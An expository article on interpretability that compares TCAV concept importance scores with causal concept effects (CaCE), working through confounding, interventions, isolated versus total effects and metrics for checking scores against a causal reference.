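# Causal concept effects as a reference standard for concept importance scores

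## Concept importance scores and why they need a reference

A concept importance score is a number meant to measure how much a concept matters when a neural network predicts a class. A concept is any property of an input that a person can name, such as "striped", "blonde hair" or "contains a dog". Older tools for explaining neural networks mostly attach a weight to each pixel or other raw feature. A map of pixel weights can show which parts of a photograph influenced the prediction, but it does little to show whether the sex of the person in the white coat affects a network that recognises doctors. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2018) introduced the best-known concept importance score, TCAV (Testing with Concept Activation Vectors), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* to answer such questions.

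TCAV scores a concept's importance from a network's internal values. The causal concept effect (CaCE) is the average change in the network's output when someone changes the concept in the input and keeps everything else the same. Goyal, Feder and colleagues defined this effect in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)* (2019, revised 2020) and argued that TCAV can give a high score to a concept the network does not use. CaCE can therefore serve as a reference for checking TCAV and similar scores.

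Their opening example concerns whether cars matter to a classifier that labels photographs BICYCLE. Cars and bicycles often appear together in its training photographs, with a correlation of 0.8. But the photographs are varied enough, and the network powerful enough, that it has learned to recognise bicycles without relying on cars, so editing the cars out of a photograph barely changes the BICYCLE output.

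Someone who compares photographs with and without cars will find much higher BICYCLE outputs where there are cars, so cars matter a good deal in a statistical sense. Someone who looks inside the network may find a pattern of internal activity that goes with cars, and may find that strengthening it raises the BICYCLE output, which is roughly what TCAV checks. Someone who edits the cars out and sees no change in the BICYCLE output will conclude that cars do not matter at all. All three can be right about what they measured. But if the explanation is meant to help decide whether to deploy the model, or whether it treats some group unfairly, the editing experiment is probably the one that matters, because it shows what the output would have been if the picture had been different.

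### How TCAV arrives at a score

A neural network computes in layers. Each layer transforms the previous layer's list of numbers into a new list, called its activations. The last layer produces one raw number per class, the logit, which a final step converts into a probability. If we split the network at a chosen layer, a(x) denotes the activations that image x produces there, and h_k denotes the rest of the network, which maps those activations to the logit of class k. The gradient of h_k gives, for each activation, the rate at which the logit changes when that activation increases slightly and the others stay fixed.

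Suppose a user wants to know whether stripes matter to the class "zebra". The user collects images that show the concept (any striped objects) and a set of random images. The concept need not be among the network's classes, and its images need not come from the training data. The sets can be small. Kim and colleagues used 30 search-engine pictures per concept for the class "dumbbell", and *TCAV Image*, a tutorial for the open-source interpretability library Captum, uses 120.

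The user runs both sets through the network, records the activations at the chosen layer, and trains a separate linear classifier to tell the two groups apart. The classifier draws a flat boundary through the space of activations, with the striped images mostly on one side. The concept activation vector (CAV) is the direction at right angles to this boundary, pointing to the striped side.

Next come the zebras. For each zebra photograph the user computes whether a very small step along the CAV would raise the zebra logit. The quantity that settles this is the directional derivative,

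S(x) = ∇h_k(a(x)) · v

where ∇h_k is the gradient, v is the CAV scaled to length one, and the dot means "multiply entry by entry and add up". Imagine a layer with only two activations and a CAV of (0.6, 0.8). A photograph with gradient (2, −1) gives S = 1.2 − 0.8 = 0.4, so the step raises the logit. A photograph with gradient (1, −1) gives S = 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2, and the step lowers it. The sign depends only on the angle between the gradient and the CAV, as Li, in *Detecting Concepts*, points out: positive below 90 degrees, negative above.

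The TCAV score is the share of positive signs:

TCAV = (number of class-k images with S(x) > 0) / (number of class-k images)

If 80 of 100 zebra photographs have a positive derivative, the score is 0.8. The score counts only the signs of the derivatives, so 80 tiny positive ones and 20 enormous negative ones also give 0.8. It therefore doesn't measure what share of the prediction stripes account for, or how far the zebra output would fall without them. Kim and colleagues noted that the sizes could be used as well, and the Captum library reports a magnitude next to the count. Captum's tutorial averages gradients along a path instead of taking a single one, and stripes score 0.98 or 1.0 for 50 zebra photographs at each of the three layers it examines.

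A score of 0.5 usually means that the concept has no consistent influence on the class. A random direction is as likely to make an acute angle with a given gradient as an obtuse one, so over many random directions about half the derivatives are positive. Wenkmann and Garreau (2026) therefore take 0.5 as neutral in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, where scores near 1 mean that the concept pushes towards the class and low scores mean that it pushes away.

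However, a concept that strongly raises the logit in half of the images and strongly lowers it in the other half also scores 0.5, despite having plenty of influence. If the logit does not respond to the CAV at all, the score is 0, the same as for a concept that opposes the class in every image, because the formula counts a derivative of exactly zero as "not positive". In *α-TCAV*, Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026) trace this to the hard cut-off at zero and propose a smooth count in which a derivative near zero contributes about a half.

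Any two sets of images yield a CAV, even two random sets. Kim and colleagues guard against meaningless CAVs by training the CAV many times, typically 500, each time against a new random set. They then run a two-sided t-test on the resulting scores, using a stricter threshold to allow for multiple tests (a Bonferroni correction). If the test rejects a mean score of 0.5, they treat the concept as significantly related to the class.

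Versions that need less computation are now in use. Li recommends at least 10 random sets and compares the concept's scores with those of random CAVs, which use a random set in place of the concept images. Captum makes the same comparison with only four random sets. Some repetition is clearly necessary. Wenkmann and Garreau warn that a practitioner may get a score of 0.7 in one run and 0.5 in another for the same model and concept.

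Li reproduces an example from the TCAV code repository in which "striped" and "zigzagged" both pass the test for the class "zebra", while "dotted" fails, although few people would describe a zebra as zigzagged. Zigzags and stripes may produce similar activations, or the network may respond to something zigzag-like in a zebra's coat, and the test cannot distinguish these explanations. It shows that a score is not due to the particular random images the user sampled, but not why the CAV aligns with the class. If a CAV for cars partly captures bicycles because the two occur together, it will do so in all 500 runs, and the result will be significant.

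### Confounding and intervention

Cars and bicycles appear in the same photographs largely because both belong on streets. Comparing photographs with cars to photographs without them therefore also compares photographs with many bicycles to photographs with few, which is an example of confounding. *Can Post-Training Transform LLMs into Causal Reasoners?* (2026) lists the usual criteria for a confounder, which are that it causes the outcome, accompanies the supposed cause, and is not a consequence of that cause. Bicycles meet all three criteria because they cause the BICYCLE output, they accompany cars, and cars do not cause them.

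Concept scores can make one concept appear to have the effect of another. Yeh, Kim and Ravikumar (2022), in *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks*, describe a model whose output depends only on whether an animal is black or white. Cats and dogs are equally common in the dataset, but nine in ten cats are white and nine in ten dogs are black. The CAV for "cat" may then be close to the CAV for colour, and TCAV may link "cat" to the model's output even though the output does not depend on whether the animal is a cat.

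Experimenters deal with confounding by setting the suspected cause themselves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) describes an intervention as a process that sets a variable by overriding its normal causes, while leaving every other mechanism unchanged. In the entry's example, the flame in a gas grill normally depends on the gas and the igniter. Someone who pours kerosene into the grill and lights it with a match sets the flame regardless of both, and the meat still cooks according to the flame it gets. Randomised drug trials aim to do the same by assigning the drug with a coin flip, so that education and health insurance no longer affect who takes it.

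The do-operator is the notation for this. do(C = 1) means setting C to 1 regardless of what it would have been otherwise, while conditioning on C = 1 means looking only at the cases where C happened to be 1. Conditioning therefore also selects for whatever tends to accompany C = 1. *A cubical formalisation of topos causal models* (2026) contains a machine-checked proof of the difference in an extreme case. Suppose a hidden cause U is 1 with probability p, strictly between 0 and 1, and X and Y both copy U. Y is always 1 in the cases where X is 1, but if we force X to be 1, Y is 1 only with probability p, because X has no effect on Y.

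### CaCE and ConExp

Let f(I) be the classifier's output for image I, let C be 1 if the concept is present and 0 if it is absent, and let E stand for an average over images. Goyal and colleagues define

CaCE = E[f(I) | do(C = 1)] − E[f(I) | do(C = 0)]

In other fields this quantity goes by the name of average treatment effect. As a baseline for comparison they use the same expression with the intervention taken out, which they name ConExp, for conditional expectation:

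ConExp = E[f(I) | C = 1] − E[f(I) | C = 0]

An invented set of 100 photographs shows how much the two can differ. In the table, the correlation between cars and bicycles is exactly 0.8, as in the BICYCLE example. The classifier outputs 0.9 for any photograph with a bicycle and 0.1 for any without one.

| Kind of photograph | How many | Output as it stands | Output with a car put in or kept | Output with any car taken out |
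|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bicycle and car | 45 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Bicycle, no car | 5 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Car, no bicycle | 5 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Neither | 45 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

ConExp is the difference between the average output for the 50 photographs that have a car and the average for the 50 that don't. With a car, the average is (45 × 0.9 + 5 × 0.1) / 50 = 0.82. Without one, it is (5 × 0.9 + 45 × 0.1) / 50 = 0.18, so ConExp is 0.64. CaCE is the difference between the average output after putting a car into all 100 photographs and the average after taking the cars out of all 100. Both averages are 0.50, so CaCE is zero.

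The ConExp of 0.64 comes entirely from bicycles. They appear in 90% of the photographs with cars and 10% of those without, a difference of 0.8. A bicycle also raises the output by 0.8, and 0.8 × 0.8 is 0.64. A different classifier might use cars a little, so that its output is 0.8 with a bicycle and 0.1 without, plus 0.1 whenever a car is present. CaCE would then rise from 0 to 0.1, but ConExp would rise only from 0.64 to 0.66, which is easy to miss.

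With a table this tidy, one could find the causal effect without editing a single photograph. Compare car with no car among the photographs that contain a bicycle, do the same among those that do not, and average the two gaps according to how common each group is. Both gaps are zero for the original classifier. This is a case of backdoor adjustment, for which *Can Post-Training Transform LLMs into Causal Reasoners?* gives the general formula:

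P(Y = y | do(X = x)) = Σ_z P(Y = y | X = x, Z = z) · P(Z = z)

Here Z has to block every route by which something other than X could make X and Y vary together. In the table, Z is just the presence of a bicycle. In natural photographs, it might have to cover background, lighting, time of day, the camera and much else. Goyal and colleagues see little hope of listing all of these, so they prefer methods that change the image or approximate such a change.

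In the causal model, concepts and chance factors produce an image, and the classifier turns the image into an output. A drug trial cannot observe the same patient both with and without the drug, but anyone who has the network can run it on a photograph of a street with a car and on a version without the car. The hard part is getting the second version, called a counterfactual input, in which the car is gone but everything that does not depend on it remains.

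CaCE therefore always depends on how the images are produced. Pasting the same cut-out of a car into every scene may give a different effect from adding cars as they naturally occur, so the choice of effect matters. The definition also assumes that one concept can change while the others stay the same, which is false for concepts that exclude each other.

### The claim under test

Kim and colleagues present the TCAV score as a measure of a concept's influence on a prediction, and call concepts with high scores important to the class. The page accompanying their code describes TCAV as a method for understanding what signals a network uses for its predictions. "Influence" and "use" are causal words, so they imply a claim that can be checked. If a network uses stripes to recognise zebras, removing only the stripes should, at least on average, lower the zebra output. The check is imperfect because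 a network with plenty of other evidence, such as the mane and the shape of the body, might give the same output without the stripes even though stripes do feed into its computation. Still, someone who reads "cars are important to BICYCLE" and then finds that adding or removing cars doesn't change the output has good reason to feel misled.

Goyal and colleagues describe TCAV as relying purely on correlations, which seems slightly too harsh. The directional derivative measures how a small change to the activations would affect the logit, and Kim and colleagues class their method among those that perturb a model to see how it responds. The CAV is the correlational part, because the helper classifier finds whatever direction best separates the car images from the random ones. If most of the car images also contain bicycles, that direction can partly represent bicycles, and a step along it then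 raises the BICYCLE logit for reasons unrelated to cars.

There is little dispute about the practical conclusion. Been Kim, the first author of the TCAV paper, also co-wrote the CaCE paper and the later review by Yeh and colleagues, which states that TCAV captures only an associative relationship between concept and prediction, while CaCE captures a causal one. How often this makes a TCAV score misleading in practice is an empirical question. On artificial images built by Goyal and colleagues, TCAV gave colour the maximum score of 1.0 when its exact effect was zero, but they had deliberately made colour and class strongly correlated.

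The 2026 papers on TCAV by Wenkmann and Garreau and by Schnoor and colleagues mostly address a different weakness, which is that scores vary with the sample of images. A perfectly repeatable score can still attribute the effect of bicycles to cars. Wenkmann and Garreau acknowledge that their analysis does not determine which way of computing CAVs works best on downstream tasks, since such comparisons are difficult without a ground truth. A causal effect can provide a ground truth for whether a network uses a concept, if someone can produce the counterfactual images.

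## Choosing which causal effect serves as the reference

"The" causal effect of cars on the BICYCLE output could mean the change in one photograph or the average change over many, and the change could be in the logit or the probability. It also depends on whether removing the cars from a rush-hour street removes their exhaust haze too. These effects can differ in size and even in sign, so researchers must choose one before measuring. If they choose after seeing the TCAV scores, they can make TCAV look better or worse.

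### Where the intervention enters

Goyal and colleagues define their effect inside a structural causal model, which is a set of equations that each describe the mechanism producing something. With the classifier written out as a third line, the model is

(C₀, C₁, …, C_k) = h(ε_C)

I = g(C₀, C₁, …, C_k, ε_I)

output = f(I)

The C's are the concepts, each 1 or 0. The function h turns random noise ε_C into a full list of concept values, and it introduces the correlation between cars and bicycles. The function g makes an image from that list and from separate noise ε_I, which determines everything the list doesn't specify, such as the camera angle. The classifier f then produces the output. Anyone who has the network knows f exactly, but g may be anything from a simple drawing program to the real-world process by which streets, weather and cameras produce a photograph.

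The intervention is one extra line between the first equation and the second:

C₀ = a

The function h still supplies every concept, but the new line overwrites its value for C₀ and changes nothing else in the model. If h drew "bicycle, no car" and the line sets cars to 1, g receives "bicycle, car". Every image now has a car, whether or not it has a bicycle, so cars and bicycles are no longer correlated.

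### One image or an average

CaCE averages over both kinds of noise. The individual effect (ICaCE) keeps the noise behind one particular input and changes only the concept. Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERTy*, a benchmark for explanations of text models, write it as

ICaCE = E[f(X) | do(C = c′), noise = ε] − f(x_ε)

where x_ε is the original input. If the noise pins down everything else, this is just the output for the counterfactual input minus the output for the original. Goyal and colleagues work through a face photograph to which a classifier gives a 0.88 probability of "woman". For a generated version without the eyeglasses the probability is 0.40, so the glasses have an individual effect of 0.48.

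The choice between individual and average effects depends on the explanation being tested. *Walk the Talk?* (Matton, Ness and colleagues, 2025) checks the reasons that language models give for their answers. It uses individual effects because each explanation concerns one question. TCAV gives one score to a whole class, so an average effect is the natural reference.

The individual effect also requires more evidence. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026), a position paper, sorts claims about models by the computer scientist Judea Pearl's "causal ladder", whose rungs are association, intervention and counterfactual. Evidence from one rung does not support claims on the next. The paper's running example is a language model that refuses some requests. If a researcher changes the model's activations and refusals become more common,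 this is evidence that the change affects refusal on the prompts tested. It doesn't show that the researcher has found *the* refusal mechanism, or that the result will hold for new prompts. Counterfactual evidence supports a claim about one particular run, such as "the model would have refused this prompt", but does not by itself support claims about other inputs.

The same limits apply to images. An average effect can support the claim that putting cars into scenes like these, in this way, raises the output by 0.1 on average, but not the claim that a particular photograph got its label because of the car. One could compute the average without any matched pairs, by making a batch of images with cars and a separate batch without, and comparing the mean outputs.

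To support a claim about a concept's effect on an individual image, a researcher has to infer the noise behind that image, change the concept, and run the equations forward again. Joshi and colleagues regard such claims as largely unverifiable without controlled supervision. Image classifiers are an easier case than most because f is known and usually deterministic, so the only difficulty is producing the right counterfactual image. This is easy too if the researcher generated the original image with a program, because the noise is recorded.

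It also matters which images go into the average. TCAV uses images of one class, and a reference that averages over every class could disagree with it simply because stripes matter differently for zebras than for sofas. Restricting the reference to the same class removes this difference. But *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations* (Bjøru, Lysnæs-Larsen et al., 2025) points out that if images are selected by the model's predicted class, the intervention may change the prediction that put an image in the group. The average then becomes a counterfactual quantity and needs the stronger evidence. Selecting by true label avoids this as long as the concept does not affect the label.

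### Values, signs and outputs

Colour, unlike the presence of a car, has many values. Goyal and colleagues handle this by comparing two values at a time:

CaCE(C₀, f, a, b) = E[f(I) | do(C₀ = a)] − E[f(I) | do(C₀ = b)]

Swapping a and b flips the sign of the effect, and the effect of red against blue plus the effect of blue against green equals the effect of red against green. So with 13 colours, 12 comparisons against a fixed base determine all the others. To summarise the effects in one number, Goyal and colleagues choose a base value b and average over the remaining values. Their printed formula divides by N, the number of values, but it should divide by N − 1 because the base is excluded. A CAV for "red" comes from comparing red images with assorted others, so its closest causal counterpart is probably the effect of red against an average of the other colours.

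Averaging signed effects can hide a concept's influence. Matton and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 which of two candidates was better qualified to be a nurse. It chose candidate A 26% of the time when A was a man and B a woman, and 70% of the time after the researchers swapped the sexes, an increase of 44 percentage points. If A had been the woman in the original question, the same preference would have produced a decrease, and over a mixed set of questions the increases and decreases would cancel. Matton and colleagues instead use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are and is never negative.

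Unsigned effects have their own drawbacks. They don't show whether a concept pushes towards the class or away from it, which is half of what TCAV is meant to report. Random flaws in the counterfactual images also no longer cancel out in the average, so a concept with no effect on the network will seem to have a small one. The scale can mislead too. For a ten-class digit classifier, Goyal and colleagues average the absolute change in probability over the classes. Even if the network's prediction switches from one digit with probability 1 to another with probability 1, two classes change by 1 and eight by 0, so the average is only 0.2.

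The size of the effect also depends on whether it is measured in logits or probabilities. Adding 1 to the logit of a two-class model raises a probability of 0.50 to 0.73, but raises 0.99 only to 0.996. An effect on probabilities will therefore look small wherever the network is already confident, as an accurate network usually is on images of zebras.

Logits and probabilities can even move in opposite directions. Suppose a concept raises the BICYCLE logit from 2 to 3 and the logit of MOTORBIKE, the only other class, from 1 to 4. The BICYCLE probability then drops from 0.73 to 0.27. TCAV uses the logit, whereas Goyal and colleagues and Toker and colleagues measure effects on probabilities, so some disagreement between TCAV scores and those effects could come from this difference alone.

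Users may care about neither number and want to know whether the decision changes. Bjøru and colleagues compute the probability that an intervention is enough to change it. Nokhbeh Zaeem and Komeili (2021), in *Cause and Effect*, consider whether a concept is necessary or sufficient for a class. For example, lab coats are necessary if all images classified as "doctor" contain them, and sufficient if everyone in a lab coat is classified as a doctor. An average effect doesn't establish either relation. However, both can hold through correlation alone, if doctors and lab coats always appear together.

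### Isolated and total effects

In the model of Goyal and colleagues, h produces all the concepts at once, and overwriting one leaves the others unchanged. This gives the isolated effect, usually called the direct effect in causal inference. Toker and colleagues instead get the total effect, because they specify which concepts cause which and let a change to one concept alter the concepts that depend on it.

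An invented example shows how much the two effects can differ. A network labels photographs CITY. Its output is 0.2, plus 0.1 if it is night, plus 0.5 if the street lamps are lit. Half of the photographs show night scenes. Nightfall switches the lamps on, though imperfectly, so they are lit in 90% of night scenes and 10% of day scenes, or half of all scenes.

| Average output | Every scene set to night | Every scene set to day | Effect of night |
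|---|---|---|---|
| Lamps left as they were (isolated) | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.10 |
| Lamps allowed to follow (total) | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

The missing 0.40 is the indirect effect through the lamps, 0.5 × (0.9 − 0.1). *Diffusion Counterfactual Generation with Semantic Abduction* (2025) defines the corresponding edits for single images. For example, the output might be 0.2 for a day scene with the lamps off. Changing day to night but leaving the lamps off raises the output to 0.3, a direct change of 0.1. Keeping the daylight but turning the lamps on, as they would have been at night, raises it from 0.2 to 0.7, an indirect change of 0.5. Making both edits raises it to 0.8.

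Without any intervention, the output averages 0.75 on the night photographs and 0.25 on the day photographs, so ConExp is 0.50. That is five times the isolated effect, but it equals the total effect because nothing in this example confounds night with the output. If TCAV gave "night" a high score because the CAV had picked up street lamps, the score would be wrong with the isolated effect as the reference, but arguably right with the total effect. The case of cars and bicycles is less ambiguous. Cars don't cause bicycles to be on the street, so both effects are zero and a high score for cars is misleading under either reference.

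The isolated effect may depend on the values at which one holds the other concepts. Suppose that darkness adds 0.2 to the CITY output, but only when the lamps are lit. The isolated effect of night is 0.10 when averaged over all the photographs and 0.18 when averaged over the night photographs alone. *Isolated Causal Effects of Natural Language* (Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael, 2024), which studies how a text's wording affects its readers, therefore includes the distribution of everything else in the definition of the effect. Its two practical options are the distribution over all the texts and the distribution over only those that have the attribute.

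They also distinguish the isolated effect from a "natural" one, in which the rest of the text varies as it usually does with the attribute. Funny film scripts, for example, tend to be optimistic. The natural effect of humour includes the influence of optimism even if the humour did not cause the optimism, so it is not a total effect, though it can look like one.

Matton and colleagues prefer the isolated effect because they expect a model's explanation to mention what directly influenced the answer. Bjøru and colleagues argue for the total effect because, unlike the isolated effect, it doesn't depend on which concepts the researcher names. If "young" is the only named concept, its isolated effect includes any effect age has through hair, glasses and skin, and so equals the total effect. If the researcher also names every visible sign of age, holding them all fixed leaves nothing to change,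 so the isolated effect is zero.

In their results for a classifier of young and old faces, the gap between the two effects was large for one woman but small across all the faces classified as young. Making the woman old while holding grey hair and glasses fixed had zero probability of changing the prediction, because the resulting image was still classified as young. When grey hair and glasses could change with her age, the probability was 0.121. Across all the faces classified as young, the two probabilities were 0.966 and 0.972, though the gap was larger for makeup and attractiveness.

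The total effect depends on a causal graph of the concepts, which data alone do not determine. Bjøru and colleagues used a language model to help decide the direction of the arrows, and treated age and gender as independent although the two are correlated in their photographs. They concede that an arrow from gender to smiling is debatable.

The isolated effect seems the better reference for checking whether a network relies on cars or on the bicycles that appear with them, provided the researcher lists the concepts held fixed. The total effect is probably more useful for predicting how a hiring model would treat applicants if their circumstances changed.

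### How the images are made

Goyal and colleagues put a subscript g on the average to show that the effect depends on how the images are made. If the process pastes a cut-out car into the middle of every scene, the car will sometimes cover the bicycle, and the BICYCLE output will fall even if the network does not use cars to detect bicycles. A process that places cars along the kerb might show no effect. Both results would be correct for their own process, but only the second would be very informative about cars as they normally appear.

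A learned generator may also mix isolated and total effects. Bjøru and colleagues note that a generator trained with "young" as its only concept may learn to add grey hair whenever it makes someone old. When "grey hair" is a separate input, training encourages the generator to separate the two concepts. Joshi and colleagues describe a related problem inside networks, where the measured effect of replacing activations may reflect where the replacement came from or how strongly the researcher applied it.

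Some interventions have no clear meaning under any process. Mutually exclusive concepts break the assumption behind CaCE, and they are common. *Causal Concept Explanations for Deep Neural Models* (Rountree, Verma and colleagues, 2026) tests its method on a driving task where exactly one of "left", "right" and "straight" applies to each input, and on a flying task where an aircraft cannot climb and dive at once. In the driving task, switching off "straight" means switching on "left" or "right". The sensible fix is to treat direction as one concept with three values and compare them in pairs.

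Vagueness in a concept is harder to fix. An instruction to make a face "not young" doesn't specify whether the person should be 50 or 90, and the effect may differ greatly between those ages. Bjøru and colleagues also found a problem with their generator, which represents age only as young or not young. When it changes another concept in an image of a young person who is close to old, it tends to make the person look younger, even though "young" is supposed to stay fixed. The change in output may then come from the altered age, even though the researcher attributes it to the other concept.

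The meaning of "absent" can be just as unclear. Matton and colleagues distinguish replacing a concept's value with another from removing the information so that a reader can't tell the value. It is easy to leave someone's age out of a text but hard to remove it from an image of their face.

Lin and colleagues require overlap, which means that the attribute must be sometimes present and sometimes absent whatever the rest of the text is like. If every zebra in a dataset has stripes, no comparison within the dataset can separate the effect of stripes from the effect of being a zebra, and a generator trained on it has no examples of zebras without stripes. An illustrator could still paint the stripes out, and the effect on the classifier's output would be well defined under that process. But its interpretation would be doubtful, because a lower output might mean that the classifier relies on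 stripes or just that the picture is unlike anything it was trained on.

### Whether TCAV answers a different question

A defender of TCAV could object to comparing it with CaCE, because the two measure different quantities and can disagree without either being wrong. TCAV measures sensitivity to a small change in the activations at a single layer. CaCE measures the effect of changing the input, for example by adding a car to the image, and that change passes through all the earlier layers before it reaches those activations.

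Joshi and colleagues list interventions on inputs, on activations and on learned representations as separate queries. Rountree and colleagues, who measure effects by swapping a network's internal representations of concepts, state that they make no claim about the effects of inputs. Bjøru and colleagues found that TCAV ranked facial features differently from their own intervention scores. They called the differences "to be expected", because TCAV derives its directions from labelled examples without causal considerations.

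The internal question can also be worth asking for its own sake. *Probing the Probes* (2025) uses TCAV to test whether a direction learned for "dog" affects the model's outputs as a dog direction should. Steps along it raised the outputs for dog breeds about 70% of the time and those for most other ImageNet classes about half the time, as one would hope.

But people seldom report TCAV scores in those terms. Kim and colleagues speak of influence, and *E-TCAV* (2026), which proposes a faster approximation, describes TCAV as a way to quantify the effect of human-understandable concepts on a model's prediction. A high score for cars then reads as a claim about cars, and the editing experiment can show that claim is false even if a step along the CAV raises the BICYCLE logit.

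The habit extends beyond TCAV. Joshi and colleagues annotated 186 claims from 50 papers on model internals and found that readers could take roughly half as stronger than the evidence allowed. They attributed this to unsettled terminology rather than unreliable findings.

Concept activation vectors (CAVs) are also classed as a form of probing, which shows only that a separate classifier can predict the concept from the activations. That description fits the CAV itself but not the directional derivative along it, which is zero if the rest of the network doesn't use that direction.

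The reply therefore succeeds against the usual reading of the score, but part of the objection still holds. A gap between TCAV and CaCE does not prove that TCAV miscalculated anything, and some of the gap may come from a badly matched reference. For a fair comparison, the reference should use images of the same class, measure the effect on the logit, and keep the sign. The researcher should also report the total effect wherever one concept plausibly causes another, since a score that looks inflated against the isolated effect may not look inflated against the total. TCAV will also return a score for a concept that nobody can add or remove on its own, but there is then no causal effect to check it against.

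## Comparing a score with an effect on a different scale

In one test on artificial images, Goyal and colleagues trained a network to tell horizontal bars from vertical ones. They made 60% of the horizontal bars and 40% of the vertical ones red. Colour's TCAV score was 0.76, while its exact causal effect was 0.00. The score is a share of images and the effect is a change in output, so the difference of 0.76 has no meaning as a measure of TCAV's error.

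Subtracting also gives misleading results for other scores. A concept with a neutral score of 0.5 and no effect would have an error of 0.5, even though the score and the effect agree. A concept with a score of 0, which normally means that it lowers the model's output for the class in every image, would have no error if its effect were zero.

We can compare the score and the effect on whether a concept matters, in which direction, and which concepts matter more. Comparing their sizes also requires working out how large an effect a given score stands for. These comparisons can give different answers. Suppose, for example, that random CAVs score 0.50 on average for an invented BICYCLE classifier, and almost always between 0.40 and 0.60.

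| Concept | Effect on the BICYCLE logit | TCAV score | Score minus random mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wheels | +4.0 | 0.98 | +0.48 |
| Rider | +1.0 | 0.92 | +0.42 |
| Road | +0.4 | 0.88 | +0.38 |
| Car | 0.0 | 0.76 | +0.26 |
| Open water | −0.8 | 0.30 | −0.20 |

### Detection and sign

The last column moves the neutral point of the score to zero:

centred score = mean TCAV score of the concept's CAVs − mean TCAV score of random CAVs

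Rahman, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals*, make this correction for networks that recognise melanoma. They call the result the "TCAV effect", although it is still a share of images and not a causal effect. Using the measured mean is safer than assuming 0.5, because their random CAVs all compare one fixed set of images with other sets, and a peculiarity of the fixed set could push all the random scores the same way. The baseline matters most for concepts near neutral, since a score of 0.53 is positive against a baseline of 0.50 but negative against 0.56. It doesn't affect the order of concepts that share a baseline.

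For detection, the researcher decides separately whether the score differs from those of random CAVs and whether the effect differs from zero. The second decision needs a limit, fixed in advance, below which an effect counts as none. An interval that includes zero is not enough to show that there is no effect, because it may include zero only because it is very wide. With a limit of 0.1 logits, four of the five invented concepts have an effect. TCAV detects all five, so it has four hits and one false alarm, the car. It is best to report false alarms and misses separately, since a method that scores every concept as important will have no misses.

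Sign agreement applies only to the concepts that have an effect:

sign agreement = (concepts whose centred score and effect have the same sign) / (concepts with an effect)

Here it is 4 out of 4, but three of the four effects are positive, so a method that always gave positive scores would get 3 out of 4. The measure is informative only if the list includes several concepts with negative effects.

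### Rank order

Spearman's rank correlation compares two orderings of the same n items. If d is the difference between an item's two ranks, and there are no ties, then

ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

The rank correlation ρ is 1 when two orders are identical and −1 when they are opposite. The effects and scores in the table have the same order, so ρ is 1. Five concepts can be ordered in 120 ways, so an unrelated score would have a 1 in 120 chance of matching perfectly. With three concepts, the chance would be 1 in 6.

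Order-faithfulness looks at pairs instead. Gat, Calderon and colleagues (2023), in *Faithful Explanations of Black-box NLP Models Using LLM-generated Counterfactuals*, introduced it as a condition on an explanation method S. For any two concept changes C₁ and C₂,

S(C₁) > S(C₂) if and only if CaCE(C₁) > CaCE(C₂)

where S stands for the method's average score over datasets. The scores need not be accurate or even proportional to the effects. Gat and colleagues regard the condition as necessary for an explanation to be faithful. They prove that methods based on approximate counterfactuals always meet it. For any method that uses only observed data, they show that adding a hidden confounder can make it fail. The first result depends on the approximate counterfactuals giving the right output on average, which is the difficult part in practice.

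Toker and colleagues turn the condition into a measure with degrees. For one text and one pair of concept changes, with M as the method's score and k as an output class,

OF = share of classes k for which ICaCE_k(C₁) − ICaCE_k(C₂) and M_k(C₁) − M_k(C₂) have the same sign

They then average over texts and pairs. Guessing gives about 0.5, and a perfect method gets 1. The invented classifier has one output and ten pairs of concepts, all in the right order, so it scores 1 here too.

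Order-faithfulness and Spearman's correlation both suit TCAV because they depend only on the order of values, which stretching or squeezing a scale does not change. Order-faithfulness is easier to interpret, as 0.8 means that eight pairs in ten are in the right order. Spearman's correlation penalises a concept more heavily the further it is from its correct rank. Neither measure reflects how far apart the effects are, so a pair that differs by 0.01 logits counts as much as one that differs by 3. It would be sensible to leave out pairs whose order the data cannot settle.

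The result also depends on whether the ranking keeps the signs. To rank concepts by overall importance, Toker and colleagues add up the absolute effects over the output classes and average over the changes to each concept. The order of the invented concepts is then wheels, rider, water, road, car by absolute effect, and wheels, rider, road, car, water by the distance of their TCAV scores from 0.50. Ignoring the signs lowers Spearman's correlation from 1 to 0.7 and order-faithfulness from 1 to 0.8.

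### Size

Text benchmarks use an error distance, which does compare sizes. Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022), in *CEBaB*, compiled restaurant reviews along with versions in which people had rewritten one aspect, such as the food or the noise. For each pair of texts, the effect is a list of changes, one for each star rating the model can predict. The explanation method supplies a list of the same length. If u is the first list, v the second, and ‖u‖ the length of u (the square root of the sum of its squared entries), the three distances are

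cosine distance = 1 − (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

L2 distance = ‖u − v‖

norm difference = | ‖u‖ − ‖v‖ |

Cosine distance captures direction and ignores size, norm difference does the opposite, and L2 distance responds to both. Abraham and colleagues average each distance over all the pairs of texts and report the three separately. Toker and colleagues combine them:

ED = (cosine distance + L2 distance + norm difference) / 3

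The combined figure can mislead when a method's scores are on a different scale from the true effect. Suppose the true effect is (0.3, −0.3). An explanation of (−0.3, 0.3) has the opposite direction, and its distances of 2, 0.85 and 0 average 0.95. An explanation of (3, −3) has the right direction and proportions but is ten times too large. Its distances of 0, 3.82 and 3.82 average 2.55, which is much worse. The error distance therefore suits methods that predict a change in output in the same units as the reference.

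Abraham and colleagues adapt TCAV by using the directional derivative for each class instead of counting how often it is positive. Each derivative has a sign and a size, but the size is a rate of change and need not match how much the output changes when someone rewrites a review.

For the invented classifier, each concept has only one output, so the cosine distance for a single concept could only be 0 or 2, and for the car it would be undefined. The nearest equivalent is to treat the five effects as one list and the five centred scores as another. The three distances are then 0.23, 3.63 and 3.41, and their average is 2.42. If we express the effects in units of two logits instead of one, the average falls to 1.03, although the classifier and its TCAV scores are unchanged.

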